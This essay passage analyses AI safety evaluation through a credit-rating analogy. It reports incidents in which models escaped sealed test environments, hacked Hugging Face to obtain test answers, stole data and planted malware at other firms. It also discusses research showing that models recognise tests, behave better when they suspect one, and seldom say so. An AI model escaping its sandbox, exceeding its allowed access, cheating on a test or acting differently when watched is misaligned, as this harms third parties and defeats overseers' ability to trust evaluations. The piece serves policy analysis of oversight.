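The Hugging Face break-in was an accident of this kind. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. According to Freedman and Hadfield, one of the models was already publicly available and another was still in testing.

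Before the break-in, OpenAI had graded its released models no higher than High for cybersecurity. The incident was compatible with a High grade, much as a single default is compatible with an A rating, because one intrusion by several models together doesn't establish that any of them could break into many hardened systems. However, the models did exploit an unknown flaw without being asked to attack Hugging Face, which resembles part of the definition of Critical, the next level.

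Developers publish a system card when they release a model, so outsiders had no published evaluation of the model still in testing. That model was already capable of taking part in a real attack, and a third party was harmed before its release. Investors, by contrast, normally received a credit rating before they bought a security.

Freedman and Hadfield recount that after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had intruded on three other companies' systems months earlier. A contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access. The models took data from one company and left malware at another. Nobody had detected the intrusions when they happened. Anthropic later reported a fourth intrusion.

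Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, a few weeks after the first disclosure. The break-ins were strong evidence about monitoring, which Anthropic's August report still partly relied on to limit harm. They didn't refute the February rating, since none of them was a catastrophe, and the change in wording doesn't show that they caused the revision.

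Freedman and Hadfield's claim that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them is fair for the Anthropic case but too strong for the OpenAI case, where Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity and could have spoken up. In the Anthropic case, three companies had suffered break-ins without anyone raising an alarm, and the break-ins were discovered only because another developer had an accident and Anthropic was willing to look. Bondholders, by contrast, know when they haven't been paid, even if the issuer doesn't disclose it.

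Mandatory reporting would make correction more reliable. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But developers can report only what they notice, and a penalty for failing to report could discourage a company from searching old records as Anthropic did. Outside evaluators could reduce that problem by searching a sample of developers' logs.

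### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pool of mortgages, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. This evaluation awareness can affect results even if the tester is competent and has no conflict of interest.

The UK AI Security Institute has studied whether models can tell a test from real use as part of its work on alignment, which concerns whether models reliably follow the goals people intend. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated scenarios as research assistants at an AI developer. They looked for attempts to sabotage safety research and examined whether the models could distinguish the scenarios from real use. In December 2026 the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation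 in 96% of cases.

A model can consider the possibility without being convinced of it. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, recounts that Anthropic reported a figure of about 29% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The tests were different, so the two numbers don't measure a trend. The 29% is an average, and, more worryingly, suspicion was highest in the scenarios that matter most to the risk of losing control of AI, such as those in which a model might resist being shut down.

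Suspicion distorts a test only if it changes what the model does. Let *p* be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, *s* its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and *u* its rate when it doesn't. An evaluator will measure

p × s + (1 − p) × u

Suppose a model misbehaves 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of an evaluator's scenarios, the evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.3%. If it suspects a test in only 20% of its real work, customers will experience a rate of about 4%, more than 13 times as high. If it suspects a test just as often in its real work as in the evaluation, the two rates will match. The 96% figure is therefore not alarming by itself, because the evaluation's accuracy also depends on how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use and how much suspicion changes its behaviour.

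Some evidence on behaviour comes from experiments that alter a model's internal processing to weaken or strengthen its awareness of being tested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said in a talk that weakening this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and strengthening it reduced it (Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). In the notation above, *u* was larger than *s*, so ordinary tests would make the models look safer than they were.

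The opposite error is also possible, where a model mistakes the real world for a test and may do things it would otherwise avoid. In the cybersecurity tests that led to Anthropic's break-ins, the models had been told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded in September that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

A transcript in which a model never mentions being tested is weak evidence that the model took the situation to be real. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports the UK institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. This gap doesn't prove concealment, because identifying a test when asked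 is easier than noticing one spontaneously.

This limits what independence can achieve. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, honest agencies make separate errors, so an investor who sees all their ratings can average them to get closer to the truth. But evaluation awareness gives different evaluators the same error. In the numerical example, METR, Apollo and the British institute would each measure about 0.3% if the model found their tests equally recognisable, and their agreement would make a wrong result look reliable. Paying them differently or assigning them at random would not change what they measured.

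Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need "white-box" access for this reason, meaning the ability to inspect and alter a model's internal workings. Evaluators could then suppress signs that the model suspects it is being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse, as testers did with Mythos Preview. The results would still be uncertain, because altering a model's internals may change more than its suspicion.

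The Institute for Security and Technology would put less weight on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and incident handling. Real use can't be mistaken for a test in the same way, and it produces a running record of failures, as defaults do for bond investors. But the developer keeps that record, so an evaluator who wants to check a safety claim against a model's recent behavior has to ask the developer for the logs. The developer may have the most reason to refuse when the logs are most needed.
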